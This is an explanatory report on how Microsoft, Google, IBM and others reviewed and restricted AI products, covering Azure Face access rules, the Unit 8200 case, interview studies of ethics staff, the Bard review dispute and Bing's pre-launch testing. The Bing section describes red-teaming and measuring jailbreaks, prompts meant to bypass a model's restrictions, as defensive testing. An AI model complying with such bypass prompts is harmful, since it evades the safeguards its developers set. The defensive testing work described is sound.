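### The Azure Face changes of June 2022

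On 21 June 2022, the day it published the second version of the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft extended Limited Access to face recognition. It also withdrew some features of Azure Face, its service for analysing faces in images. Microsoft sorted the features into three groups:

| Feature | New customers | Existing customers |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a person, by checking one face against another or searching a database | Had to apply from 21 June 2022 | Had until 30 June 2023 to apply and get approval |
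| Inferring emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair or makeup | No access from 21 June 2022 | Could continue until 30 June 2023 |
| Finding a face in an image and detecting details such as blur, glasses or head angle | No application needed | No application needed |

Microsoft drew much the same distinction as Google had. The danger of face recognition depends on the setting, so it made sense to ask customers how they planned to use it. With emotion recognition, Microsoft doubted that the technology measured emotions, a problem that asking about intended use would not fix. It cited the lack of agreement on what "emotions" are and said that the link between expressions and feelings varies across uses, regions and groups of people.

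Microsoft worried that general access to age or gender estimates would make stereotyping and unfair denial of services easier, but it did not argue that the estimates were meaningless. It kept the retired features for its own use in accessibility products such as Seeing AI, an app that describes their surroundings to blind people. Keeping them is consistent with the reason for the withdrawal, since Microsoft controls what its own app does, but it does not answer the scientific objection to emotion recognition.

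Microsoft also let existing customers keep using emotion recognition for up to a year, which is hard to reconcile with the objection that the software could not reliably read emotions. If it could not, those customers were able to go on making unreliable judgments about people. They did need time to rewrite their products, but Microsoft could have ended emotion recognition sooner and allowed more time for hair and makeup, where a mistake usually matters less.

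Microsoft also retired the Snapshot API at the same time, which customers had used to copy biometric data from one Face subscription to another (Microsoft). Microsoft did not link this to Limited Access in its notice, but losing the tool would make it harder for an approved customer to pass a database of faces to an account that Microsoft had not approved.

### What Transparency Notes ask of a customer

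An approved customer still has to build a working system, and may not know where the technology fails. Microsoft tries to help by publishing *Transparency Notes*, which describe what a service can do, where it performs poorly and which uses to avoid. It published 33 between 2019 and May 2024 (Microsoft).

The current note for Azure Face lists the approved uses. Businesses may use face recognition to check a new bank customer against a photo ID, admit staff to a building or search a film archive, among other things. Public bodies may also use it for purposes such as finding missing persons and responding to life-threatening emergencies. They may identify a criminal suspect only if the suspect is an adult already in custody and the judiciary is independent.

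Microsoft then repeats its bans on use by or for US police and on real-time recognition through officers' mobile cameras. It tells customers to "avoid" continuous surveillance of a person, and systems with no human check or backup method. It asks them to "carefully consider" use in schools and in homes for older adults, because it has not tested the service much on people under 18 or over 65.

Customers are also told to avoid settings where people cannot refuse to enrol. Microsoft's earlier decision to support a face recognition trial in a prison seems inconsistent with that advice.

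Some of the advice prevents technical mistakes. The software returns a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each comparison, and the note explains that a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance that two photographs show the same person. A security guard who misunderstood this could detain someone on much weaker evidence than the guard thought.

To create a new Face resource, a customer must confirm that it has reviewed Microsoft's responsible AI documentation and will follow it. People routinely tick such boxes without reading. The contract adds some firmer duties. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* requires "meaningful human oversight", technical limits on inputs and outputs, and a way for people to give feedback. But the customer carries these out, so Microsoft would have to inspect the finished system to know whether a person checks the matches.

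### Withdrawal: IBM and Amazon in June 2020

Two other companies had already restricted face recognition more bluntly. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its image analysis service. Amazon hoped Congress would use the time to pass rules. Congress did not, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely.

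IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, so it did not need to know what each customer planned to do with it. This also ruled out harmless uses. Because the withdrawal covered only "general-purpose" products, IBM could still do custom work. In 2023 it took on a contract for a British government biometrics platform that would include face matching for the police and immigration authorities.

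Amazon kept selling Rekognition to customers other than the police, so it had to know which customers were police. That is easy when a police department opens an account in its own name, but harder when a contractor buys the service and gives the police the results. Google's contract for Project Maven, for example, came through an intermediary. Microsoft's ban on use "by or for" US police departments explicitly covers contractors, but the company still has to find out who a contractor is working for.

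### Client vetting and contract terms

A company that builds a custom system can ask the client what it is for. In 2018, IBM formed an AI Ethics Board of about 20 department leaders. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt face recognition to detect fevers and face coverings. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer and co-chair of the board, told Reuters that the board declined. It decided that manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy, because nobody would keep photographs for an AI database.

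The board compared the project with a solution that used no AI, a useful test that Microsoft's three triggers do not include. A reviewer who asks only whether a fever detector could cause harm may add safeguards to a product nobody needs. As with the credit deals Google refused, the client could still approach another vendor, and Reuters does not report whether it did.

The refusal may have come shortly before IBM left the market, but the dates are unclear. Reuters says the exit came "six months later", which does not fit a request made early in the pandemic and an exit announced in June 2020. The article also does not establish that the request influenced the exit.

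Vetting every client would be impractical for a company that sells standard software to thousands of businesses. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, relies more on contract terms. In August 2023 it published an acceptable use policy for its AI products. Customers may not use these products to predict protected characteristics such as race. They also may not use them to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless a person makes the final decision.

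Such terms apply to every customer and give the seller grounds to end a contract. They also rely heavily on the customer's good faith. A lender might use the software to score loan applications and have a clerk confirm the results. If the clerk approves 300 scores an hour without opening the files, a person has formally made each final decision, but the score has in effect determined it. Salesforce could learn this only by studying how the lender's staff work.

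### Checking whether customers do what they declared

In *Governing AI*, Microsoft proposed that sellers of AI adopt the "know your customer" rule from banking, including for sensitive uses. The rule requires banks to verify a customer's identity, assess the risk, and then monitor transactions for suspicious activity. Limited Access covers the first two steps fairly well but is weakest on monitoring.

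Microsoft reserves the right to verify a customer's information again, but its policy pages do not commit it to doing so on a schedule or to inspecting the customer's system. Anyone can report abuse through a web portal, but someone whom a face recognition system wrongly turns away at a stadium will probably not know which company supplied it. The policy pages also give no figures for rejected applications or for customers who lost access after breaking the terms.

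Microsoft could detect some misuse without looking at customers' data, by checking whether their usage figures fit their declared purpose. Suppose a firm declares that it will use face recognition to admit 500 employees to an office. It should have about 500 enrolled faces and perhaps 2,000 searches on a working day. If its account shows 50,000 enrolled faces and 200,000 searches, it is almost certainly doing something else. This check would miss some breaches, because a shop that secretly looks for known shoplifters might produce the same numbers as an office of similar size, but it would reveal some of the most serious ones, those that involve many people.

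In March 2024, Microsoft added a tool of this kind for generative AI, which monitors the Azure OpenAI Service for misuse. Text sent to a language model may reveal the user's purpose more readily than a photograph of a face does, since a request to write a fraudulent email is suspicious in itself.

A seller that promises its customers privacy also cannot guarantee that it knows everything they do. Hospitals, banks and governments store confidential data on Microsoft's computers and would object if its staff read it.

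### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

An investigation published in August 2025 showed the risk of a seller relying on its terms to control customers. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had used Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022 to store and analyse Palestinians' intercepted phone calls. Sources told the reporters that the system helped to guide air strikes and detentions, according to TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services*.

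Microsoft (2025) responded that its standard terms prohibit storing data obtained through mass surveillance of civilians, and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. It had earlier said it had no evidence of a breach of its terms (Reporter.gr, *Η Microsoft διέκοψε την πρόσβαση του Ισραήλ σε υπηρεσίες cloud*). On 25 September, 50 days after the investigation was published, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

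The review was still under way but had found evidence for parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Smith thanked The Guardian for its work (Common Dreams). Microsoft continued to supply cybersecurity services to Israel (Dawn).

The case is only an indirect test of Limited Access, because the reports concern cloud storage and unspecified AI services and do not mention an application form on which the unit declared its use. But the same difficulty would arise under Limited Access, where the customer also makes a promise and the seller cannot see what the customer does afterward.

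The reporters say the system ran for about three years before Microsoft acted. The delay was in finding the breach, or in acknowledging it. Once Microsoft decided to enforce its terms, it could do so quickly, because a cloud provider can switch off a service remotely.

Lack of access to the data does not fully explain the delay. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), neither Microsoft nor Covington examined the contents of the military's files. They relied entirely on Microsoft's own business records, which the company said was necessary to protect customer privacy. Microsoft therefore had the records that supported its decision to cut off services, and could presumably have checked many of them before The Guardian published anything.

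Some employees may also have known more than headquarters did. The investigation alleged that Microsoft staff worked closely with Israeli military contractors on the system's security, in some cases daily. Microsoft maintains that its executives did not know the unit was storing intercepted calls. The Israeli newspaper Globes later reported that Microsoft had examined whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems, and that the subsidiary's head was leaving. If these accounts are right, some employees had the information, but it did not reach the people who could act on it. The Sensitive Uses review has the same weakness, because it starts only when an employee reports a case.

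Relying on journalists leaves most customers unexamined. This story involved a war, insiders willing to talk and three news organisations with the resources to investigate. An employer that quietly used face recognition to track its staff would probably not attract similar attention.

Cutting off a customer may also just move the activity to a competitor willing to accept it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes a Guardian report in which intelligence sources said Unit 8200 planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's request for comment. Microsoft's decision still ended its own part in the system and probably caused the unit some disruption.

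When the review ended in 2026, Microsoft announced stricter checks before it signs contracts with security agencies, regular policy reviews when political conditions change, and an anonymous channel for reporting concerns. The checks should help with new contracts, and the channel might have revealed this case earlier if employees had trusted it. The Decoder's account of the changes does not mention routine checks on what existing customers do.

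## How well the reviews worked, according to studies and reporting

Most public information about these reviews comes from the companies that ran them. The best outside evidence is four studies, published between 2019 and 2023, based on interviews with people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) examines "ethics owners", its term for employees responsible for ethics across a company. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) examines what helped and hindered AI ethics work. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes work with product teams on the fairness checklist that Microsoft later drew on for its Standard. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines "ethics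 entrepreneurs", who had little formal authority and had to win over colleagues one at a time.

| Study | Participants | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and offices in California | Interviews, fieldwork and documents |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people (21 of them in the US) from 19 organisations | Interviews in late 2019, then a workshop with 13 groups |
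| Madaio and colleagues | 48 people at 12 companies, working on 37 products, services or consulting projects | 14 interviews and 27 design workshops |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers | Interviews, and about 40 hours observing talks and other events |

All four research groups kept the participants' employers anonymous, so their findings describe the industry and cannot be attributed to Microsoft or Google. Some of the researchers were also industry insiders. Three of the checklist study's four authors worked at Microsoft, and one of the 2023 study's four authors worked at Google.

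The samples may also be skewed. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The interviews may underrepresent people at the most secretive companies and overrepresent people with grievances, who may be more willing to talk. They are therefore better evidence of which problems occurred than of how common those problems were.

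### The power to stop a launch

Most of the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed could advise product teams but not overrule them. Product managers controlled schedules and budgets, so an ethics worker who wanted a less biased dataset might have to persuade the product team to pay for it. A former engineer said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate" for ethics staff who were holding up a launch.

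One director at a large company, who did not work on ethics, had never consulted its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the algorithms in his part of the company for racial bias. He said that small teams could not keep auditing every product and that fairness problems "rarely surface". The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but product managers are among the people who would have to ask for a review under a voluntary system like Google's.

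Auditors had similar trouble. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of people who audit algorithms, 80 percent of whom had at least once made recommendations that nobody carried out.

A small minority of participants in the 2023 study described a stricter system. Their companies required an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee had to review and approve any product found to be a "sensitive use". This closely resembles Microsoft's process, although the study does not name the companies. Participants mostly liked such systems, and one expected theirs to "catch things that might have otherwise gone through the net".

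Microsoft's central office could set conditions on a project, and any one member of Google Cloud's deal committee could block a custom contract, so some reviewers at both companies had real authority. The interviews suggest that such authority was unusual in the industry. Many people with "ethics" in their job title, possibly including some at these two companies, did not have it.

At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran at a machine learning conference, several groups of participants recommended that employees, internal committees, investors and board members all be able to veto AI systems, and that no other consideration be able to override the veto. Neither Microsoft nor Google had anything like this, since both sent their hardest cases to senior executives, who also had to think about revenue. But if so many people held a veto, one mistaken person could stop a useful product.

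### Whether reviews came early enough

Teams often consulted ethics staff only after they had trained a model and were about to release it, according to Ali and colleagues. Serious changes then had to be rushed before the deadline, if they were possible at all. Ethics workers who joined at the idea stage had better experiences and could influence a project's direction. Several participants also described problems where the right choice was not to use AI, and a team is much less likely to accept that advice once it has built the model.

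In late 2019, many companies did not act until they had to. The people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said disastrous press coverage was the most common reason for action. Some employees used this in meetings, asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Several companies created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models already being prepared for release.

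Participants in the checklist study described much the same thing from the product side. One said that fairness checks happened "by happenstance". Others said colleagues often found problems because they sat near each other or met in the hallway. Another said that competitors released something every week, and that a company would die if it spent three years developing a product.

Madaio and colleagues responded by dividing their checklist into six stages, from the first idea to updates after release, and matching each stage to moments when teams already paused their work. Participants expected that consulting the people a product affects would remain difficult, because they lacked money and methods for it. They also expected continued difficulty checking fairness after release. Teams typically tracked a live product's speed, revenue and number of users but not its fairness, even when they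 had tested fairness before release.

Microsoft's impact assessment addressed the timing problem in principle, because teams had to complete it and get it approved before development started. Google's voluntary review addressed it less well, because teams could seek a review late or not at all. The four studies give little evidence on whether Microsoft's assessment worked in practice. Three appeared before the second version of Microsoft's Standard, and the fourth does not compare companies that had such an assessment with those that did not.

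### Rewards and risks for employees

Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 did their responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Volunteers had trouble presenting the work in their performance evaluations, which most often measured the revenue they had helped generate. Some participants described stress, and some had left their organisations by October 2020, about a year after the interviews.

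Raising a concern could also damage a person's reputation. One participant in the checklist study said that without an official checkpoint, the only way to object was to be "this annoying squeaky wheel". Another recalled senior employees telling a room of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers, which is easier to say from a senior position. Dave, a participant in the 2023 study, started his company's AI ethics work and then quit. He expected that he would be the one to discover a serious problem around a launch and have to blow the whistle without any protection. Participants also told Ali and colleagues that employees from marginalised groups often felt the strongest duty to speak up and faced the greatest risk when they did.

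Product metrics made this worse. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restraining it. He never saw any while he was there, partly because the company's data systems weren't set up to produce it. Without that proof, the company carried on as before. He also had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganisations are especially harmful to people who rely on persuasion, because they have to build new relationships each time.

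A mandatory review can reduce several of these problems. One product manager told Madaio and colleagues that when a team is short of time, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes." An engineer who reports a Sensitive Use at Microsoft is following a company rule, which should be less risky than volunteering an objection. This is probably the best argument in the interviews for Microsoft's approach over Google's.

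But participants also worried that teams would treat a formal process as a box to tick. Engineers who were told to measure fairness asked whether the target was 80 or 85 percent, and ethics workers often had no answer. Participants in the checklist study warned that if there were a fixed target, teams could game it without making a product any fairer. Microsoft compromised by letting teams set their own targets, which teams could game by choosing easy ones.

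A general form may also fit a particular product badly. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues) notes that resources meant for every kind of AI system can be too general to use. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research which found that practitioners did not always use fairness tools as the designers intended, partly because of how their organisations worked.

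Metcalf and colleagues raise a deeper objection, drawing on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Vaughan concluded that engineers and managers at NASA had followed their risk procedures responsibly. Each time they judged the risk from a warning sign acceptable, the next such judgment became easier, until they were carrying on despite repeated evidence that something was wrong. An AI review could fail in the same way, even if every reviewer acted reasonably. The danger seems greatest where reviewers rely on precedent, as they did at Google and Microsoft, because an approval that went slightly too far can become the starting point for the next case. Precedent can also make reviewers stricter, as Google's repeated refusals of credit scoring show.

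### What outsiders could check

The main argument for internal review is that employees can see things outsiders cannot. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument and proposes a way to audit AI systems from inside a company. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google. External auditors can usually only feed inputs into a finished product and study the outputs, and by then the product may already have harmed people. Internal auditors can examine the training data and unfinished versions of the model, and can recommend that the company abandon the project.

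Inside access is a real advantage for reviewers. In Microsoft's imaginary example of a hospital system, someone with access to the records and to the staff who kept them could notice before release that poorer patients had left early because of the cost. An outsider who saw only the system's predictions might never work out why it predicted short stays for those patients.

However, Raji and colleagues also cite an engineering standard that defines an audit as an "independent evaluation", and employees are at best partly independent of their company. The researchers propose a fixed method that produces documents at every stage, some of which outside auditors could later use. They base this on medical devices, where US law requires manufacturers to keep evidence of how they designed and tested a device. Microsoft's impact assessments and Google's case library could serve a similar purpose,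 but the companies kept nearly all of this material private.

Metcalf and colleagues observe that companies did not address biases their own researchers had found until someone challenged the products publicly. If so, the companies needed outside pressure more than information. Participants in a workshop run by Rakova and colleagues thought inside knowledge and outside pressure worked best together, since employees know more but outsiders can speak without fearing for their jobs.

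Secrecy may also make the reviews look worse than they were. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. The public therefore hears about harmful products that got through, but seldom about those that reviewers stopped.

None of the four interview studies tested the reviewers' decisions on a sample of cases. The interviews provide a lot of evidence about the conditions in which ethics staff worked, but only indirect evidence of whether reviewers made good decisions.

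### Two episodes at Google and Microsoft

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the internal audit proposal, led Google's research team on ethical AI. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper she had co-written about the risks of large language models. Google's managers did not want the paper published with its employees' names on it. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its conduct and security rules.

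Press accounts differ on what mattered most in Gebru's case. Bove (2023) writes in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* that Google fired a leading AI ethics researcher in 2020 after she criticised its stance on diversity in its AI unit. Google disputed this.

The argument over the paper concerned how Google approved research for publication, so it doesn't show how well Google reviewed products. It is more relevant to whether employees felt safe to object. Many participants in the study by Ali and colleagues mentioned Gebru as an example of the risk that people from marginalised backgrounds face in this field. If reviewers at Google saw the same risk, some may have kept quiet about their concerns, which a count of completed reviews would not show.

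In early 2023 Microsoft laid off about 10,000 people and closed its Ethics and Society team, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that March. Bove relays Platformer's account of a leaked recording, in which executives told the team that Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott were pressing the whole company to put OpenAI's technology into its products as fast as possible. Scott also co-led Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, and so helped run the system that was supposed to restrain such pressure.

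Microsoft replied that the team had played a "key role", but that the company had been moving this work into its product and design teams for several years. It said it still had "hundreds" of people working on AI ethics, including those in the Office of Responsible AI. Some members of the closed team moved to product teams, and others lost their jobs.

Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team but kept the Office of Responsible AI, which ran the formal Sensitive Uses review. The Ethics and Society team had researched harms and advised product teams on how to apply the company's principles, so closing it removed some of the early advice that ethics workers in the interviews found most useful.

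Microsoft's defence has some merit, because many of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed wanted responsible AI work built into every product team. But an ethicist who reports to a product manager faces more pressure from launch deadlines than one on a central team. Moving people into product teams helps only if the company also changes what it rewards those teams for, and Microsoft did not mention any such change in its reply to the press.

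Other companies made similar cuts. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people in September 2022, although it said most of them had moved to product teams. Twitter cut its ethical AI team that November. The Financial Times reported that Google had also eliminated responsible AI jobs, but Google called the claims inaccurate and said it was still investing in its responsible AI teams.

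### The charge of "ethics washing"

Critics accuse companies of "ethics washing" when they advertise their ethics to protect their reputations or avoid regulation, without changing much. In the 2024 conference paper *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, Parviainen reviews the literature behind this charge and largely endorses it.

The charge that companies use ethics reviews to avoid binding rules is strongest when it does not depend on anyone being insincere. On this view, scandals create demand for laws, and companies respond by treating the scandals as ethical problems they can solve themselves. They set up programmes that examine one product at a time and leave the business model alone. They also pay for university research on ethics, which lends them credibility. They can then argue that binding rules are unnecessary. A competent and honest review would serve the company better than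 a sham because it is more convincing.

An engineer told Metcalf and colleagues that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results", and the researchers routinely heard speakers at industry events present ethics as a way to avoid government regulation. Microsoft and Google never published how many projects they refused. Google later removed its ban on weapons work, which showed how easily a company can drop a voluntary promise.

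The evidence that companies influenced research by funding universities is weaker. Parviainen reports that Oxford University received at least £17 million from Google in the 2010s, but most of it paid for technical research. Facebook gave $7.5 million for an AI ethics centre in Munich. These sums show that companies wanted to be associated with AI ethics research, but not that they influenced its conclusions. In 2023 companies could also sponsor the field's leading conference on fairness and accountability for $75,000. Sponsorship did not keep Ali and colleagues from presenting their critical findings there that year.

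Other facts count against the charge. Google Cloud turned down credit scoring work in a market it expected to be worth billions of dollars a year, and Microsoft gave up a sale to a California police department. The credit decision became policy across Google Cloud, although Parviainen writes that ethics committees inside technology companies have little power over policy. Still, none of the documented refusals seems to have threatened a main source of either company's income, as a supporter of the charge would expect.

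Ali and colleagues consider "ethics washing" too simple an explanation, because some ethics workers did get products changed, though inconsistently. They prefer *decoupling*, a term organisational sociologists use both when staff do not follow a company's policy and when they follow it but it has little effect on the outcome it was meant to improve.

This distinction helps in judging the growing number of reviews, which was the companies' favourite evidence. Microsoft's 600 reviews by May 2023 are good evidence against the first failure, since employees clearly used the process. We can learn almost nothing about the second from that total, because a review that changes nothing counts the same as one that prevents a wrongful arrest. Refused deals and redesigned products are better evidence about the second failure, but the companies chose which ones to publish.

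The claim that companies used ethics to avoid regulation is also only partly right. Microsoft publicly supported some legislation, including laws on face recognition, though a company may reasonably prefer laws that resemble the rules it already follows. The ethics workers in the 2023 study did not see their work as a substitute for law. They agreed that regulation would make executives take them more seriously, especially if it came with fines, and some hoped it would settle questions such as how large a gap in accuracy between groups is acceptable. They worried most that lawmakers would write rules too uniform for such different products, such as a requirement that every platform collect demographic data about its users.

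## Large language models under application review, 2020 to early 2023

Large language models did not fit review procedures that began with a product's purpose. These models learn from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, so the same model can summarise a contract, write software or hold a conversation, depending on its instructions. Between 2020 and 2022, Google mostly kept its language models away from the public, while Microsoft sold access to models made by OpenAI, a San Francisco company in which it had invested $1 billion in 2019. Both companies released chatbots in early 2023, which was the first large test of the review rules they had already written.

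### Google's 2021 ruling

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but did not release it. Three people who knew about the process said the company considered it too risky, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times article reprinted by Communications Today.

In 2021 the ATRC, Google's top review council, considered large language models as a group. It ruled that research on them could continue "cautiously", but that Google should not launch any such model without a full AI Principles review. Google announced the decision in its annual report without giving the council's reasons.

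The ATRC's ruling on large language models covered a type of model in any product, whereas its earlier rulings on faces and emotions had dealt with what a product did. The ruling also made review compulsory when most Google teams could still choose whether to request one. But the published version sets no standard for passing, such as an error rate or dangerous capability that would prevent a launch, so a team could comply by completing a review even if the reviewers opposed the product.

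Google was also cautious about what its researchers published. In January 2022 it barred El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a professor who worked there part-time, from publishing a paper that used mathematical theorems to argue that the largest models are more vulnerable to cyberattacks and pose unusual privacy risks. Google's reviewers asked for substantial changes, but he refused and released the paper through the École Polytechnique. He resigned in 2023, partly over what he called "research censorship". A later executive presentation at Google warned of similar privacy problems, which suggests that the company took his privacy concerns more seriously than its reviewers' response implied.

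### LaMDA and AI Test Kitchen

Google's best-documented case under the ruling is LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). Google reported that LaMDA had gone through eleven AI Principles reviews by late 2022. The company was concerned about fairness, factual accuracy and *anthropomorphisation*, people's tendency to see human traits in a machine. It tested LaMDA's answers for quality, safety and factual grounding.

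Google gave the public restricted access to LaMDA through AI Test Kitchen, a website where people could try experimental applications based on the model. This launch alone required several reviews.

The high number of reviews probably means that each covered a particular application or stage of the work. If so, Google fitted a general-purpose model into its old procedure by releasing it one use at a time. A reviewer can predict fairly well how people will use a small demonstration, but not how they will use a model that answers anything. Releasing the model this way also meant that few problems could surface afterward, because the public saw so little of it.

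### The dispute over Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following April it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Google came under pressure to respond. Kent Walker, by then the company's top lawyer, told the ATRC that Sundar Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI. Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team, attended the meeting and described it to her staff in a recording the Times reviewed. She recalled Walker telling the executives, "This is the company priority" and "Let's get in line." He asked them to fast-track AI projects, though some replied that they would maintain safety standards.

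Gennai's team had already written that chatbots could give false information, hurt users who became emotionally attached to them, and enable "tech-facilitated violence" through mass harassment online. In March 2023, two of her reviewers submitted a risk evaluation of Bard, the chatbot Google was about to release. They believed it was not ready, despite its safeguards, and recommended blocking the launch. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks.

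Gennai gave a different account. She told the Times that Bard was an experiment, so reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She told Business Insider that she had escalated the reviewers' list of risks with her additions. A group of senior leaders then approved a "limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers, according to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Google told the Times it had limited the release because of these internal debates.

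No one can tell whether Gennai played down the risks without comparing the two versions of the document. The accounts of the recommendation conflict less than they seem to. Gennai explained why reviewers should not have made one, but in the statements the Times published she did not deny that they had.

Her explanation is hard to reconcile with Google's statement a few months earlier that reviewers gave guidance on launches. If experiments were an exception, a product team could avoid an unfavourable verdict by calling its launch an experiment. Escalating a hard case was normal at Google. It matters more whether those executives knew that two reviewers had advised against the release, which is unclear from the published accounts.

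Later statements added little. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an unnamed former employee repeats the allegation that Gennai edited the review, but this person may have been one of the Times' sources. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* reports that Elizabeth Reid, a vice president in charge of search, denied at Google's antitrust trial that the company had rushed Bard out. The recording of Gennai is stronger evidence on this point because she was speaking to her own staff soon after the meeting, with no lawsuit to consider.

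Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March. Fortune (2023) reported that an Associated Press reporter who tried it found none of the disturbing behaviour that users had seen in Microsoft's chatbot. This is mildly reassuring about Google's safeguards, but one reporter's conversation could not show whether Bard would help with mass harassment or whether lonely users would come to depend on it. In February, a Google employee had called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it, in a message that almost 7,000 people saw.

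### GPT-3 on Azure: access by declared use

At first, Microsoft examined what each customer wanted to do. In November 2021 it announced the Azure OpenAI Service, which gave businesses access to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. In Microsoft's *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models*, Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI work for Azure AI, warned that such models learn from internet data containing vulgar language, racial stereotypes and personal information, so customers would need safeguards.

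Microsoft initially invited only customers with "well-defined use cases" and a plan for using the model responsibly, though others could request access, Virtualization Review (2021) reported. Microsoft's *OpenAI Service PREVIEW*, an archived page from February 2022, describes these early collaborations with customers as a way to make sure the safeguards worked in practice.

At its Build conference in 2022, Microsoft let any customer apply for access to the service and announced a system that filtered harmful content and helped detect abuse. It also added Codex, a model that writes computer code. When the service became generally available in January 2023, Microsoft wrote that developers still had to apply and describe their intended use before getting access. This was its Limited Access policy, which already covered synthetic voices and face recognition.

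A declared use restricts a language model less than it restricts a service such as face recognition, which a customer can misuse only to recognise faces. A retailer approved to summarise customer complaints with GPT-3, for example, could use the same connection to write thousands of fake reviews, because the model accepts any instruction in ordinary language. A filter for hateful or violent text would not catch them, since a fake review reads much like a real one.

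Microsoft planned to monitor customers as well as screen them. Eric Boyd, who spoke for the company at the launch, said it would check that people used the technology "for its intended purposes". Customers that Microsoft turned away could still apply for GPT-3 access through OpenAI's own service, an option mentioned on the archived service page.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models. In an October 2023 submission to the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that the companies had established the board's processes in 2021, well before any law or outside commitment required such a review.

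The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which would include its use in another product. Teams from both companies documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, drawing partly on adversarial testing and outside evaluations. The board's review also covered "model capability discovery", or attempts to find out what the model could do.

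Microsoft then did its own review of the finished product, where it could add safeguards and measure their effect. Its other procedures started from an intended use, but this arrangement could require a model to be reviewed before anyone had decided what use to sell it for.

By October 2023, the board had reviewed "several frontier models", including GPT-4, OpenAI's successor to GPT-3. Microsoft did not name the others or disclose the thresholds, so outsiders could not tell whether an earlier model should have qualified for review. It is also unclear how formal the board was at first. In 2024 a Microsoft spokesperson said a "predecessor" to the board had approved the company's first GPT-4 product. Microsoft and OpenAI may have begun joint reviews in 2021 and only later created a body with this name.

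### The review of the new Bing

The first GPT-4 product was the new version of Microsoft's Bing search engine, launched in February 2023. Users could ask it questions in a conversation, get summaries of search results and have it write poems or letters. Microsoft, working with OpenAI, began testing GPT-4 in late summer 2022 and tried to make the model produce harmful responses. A second team then attacked the search product over many rounds, while other testers used it normally and looked for faults.

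This testing found individual problems, but Microsoft also needed to know how common they were. It created measures for harmful content, statements the search results did not support, and *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions. It partly automated the measurements so it could test each change to the product before users saw it.

Microsoft matched the problems it expected with safeguards:

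| Problem | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests or answers | Software flags the text, and Bing can then withhold the answer, change the subject or show ordinary search results |
| Unsuitable behaviour in general | Standing instructions to the model, called a metaprompt |
| False or unsupported answers | Bing gives the model text from the top search results and shows users links to the sources |
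| Users who think they are talking to a person | Notices that Bing uses AI |
| Misuse that Microsoft did not foresee | A preview for a limited number of people before the wider release |

Of the launches described here, the new Bing has the fullest account of testing published by a company, covering both the model and the product. Microsoft also cites Bing as a case where its Sensitive Uses review was important, but does not say which of the three triggers Bing met or what the reviewers required.

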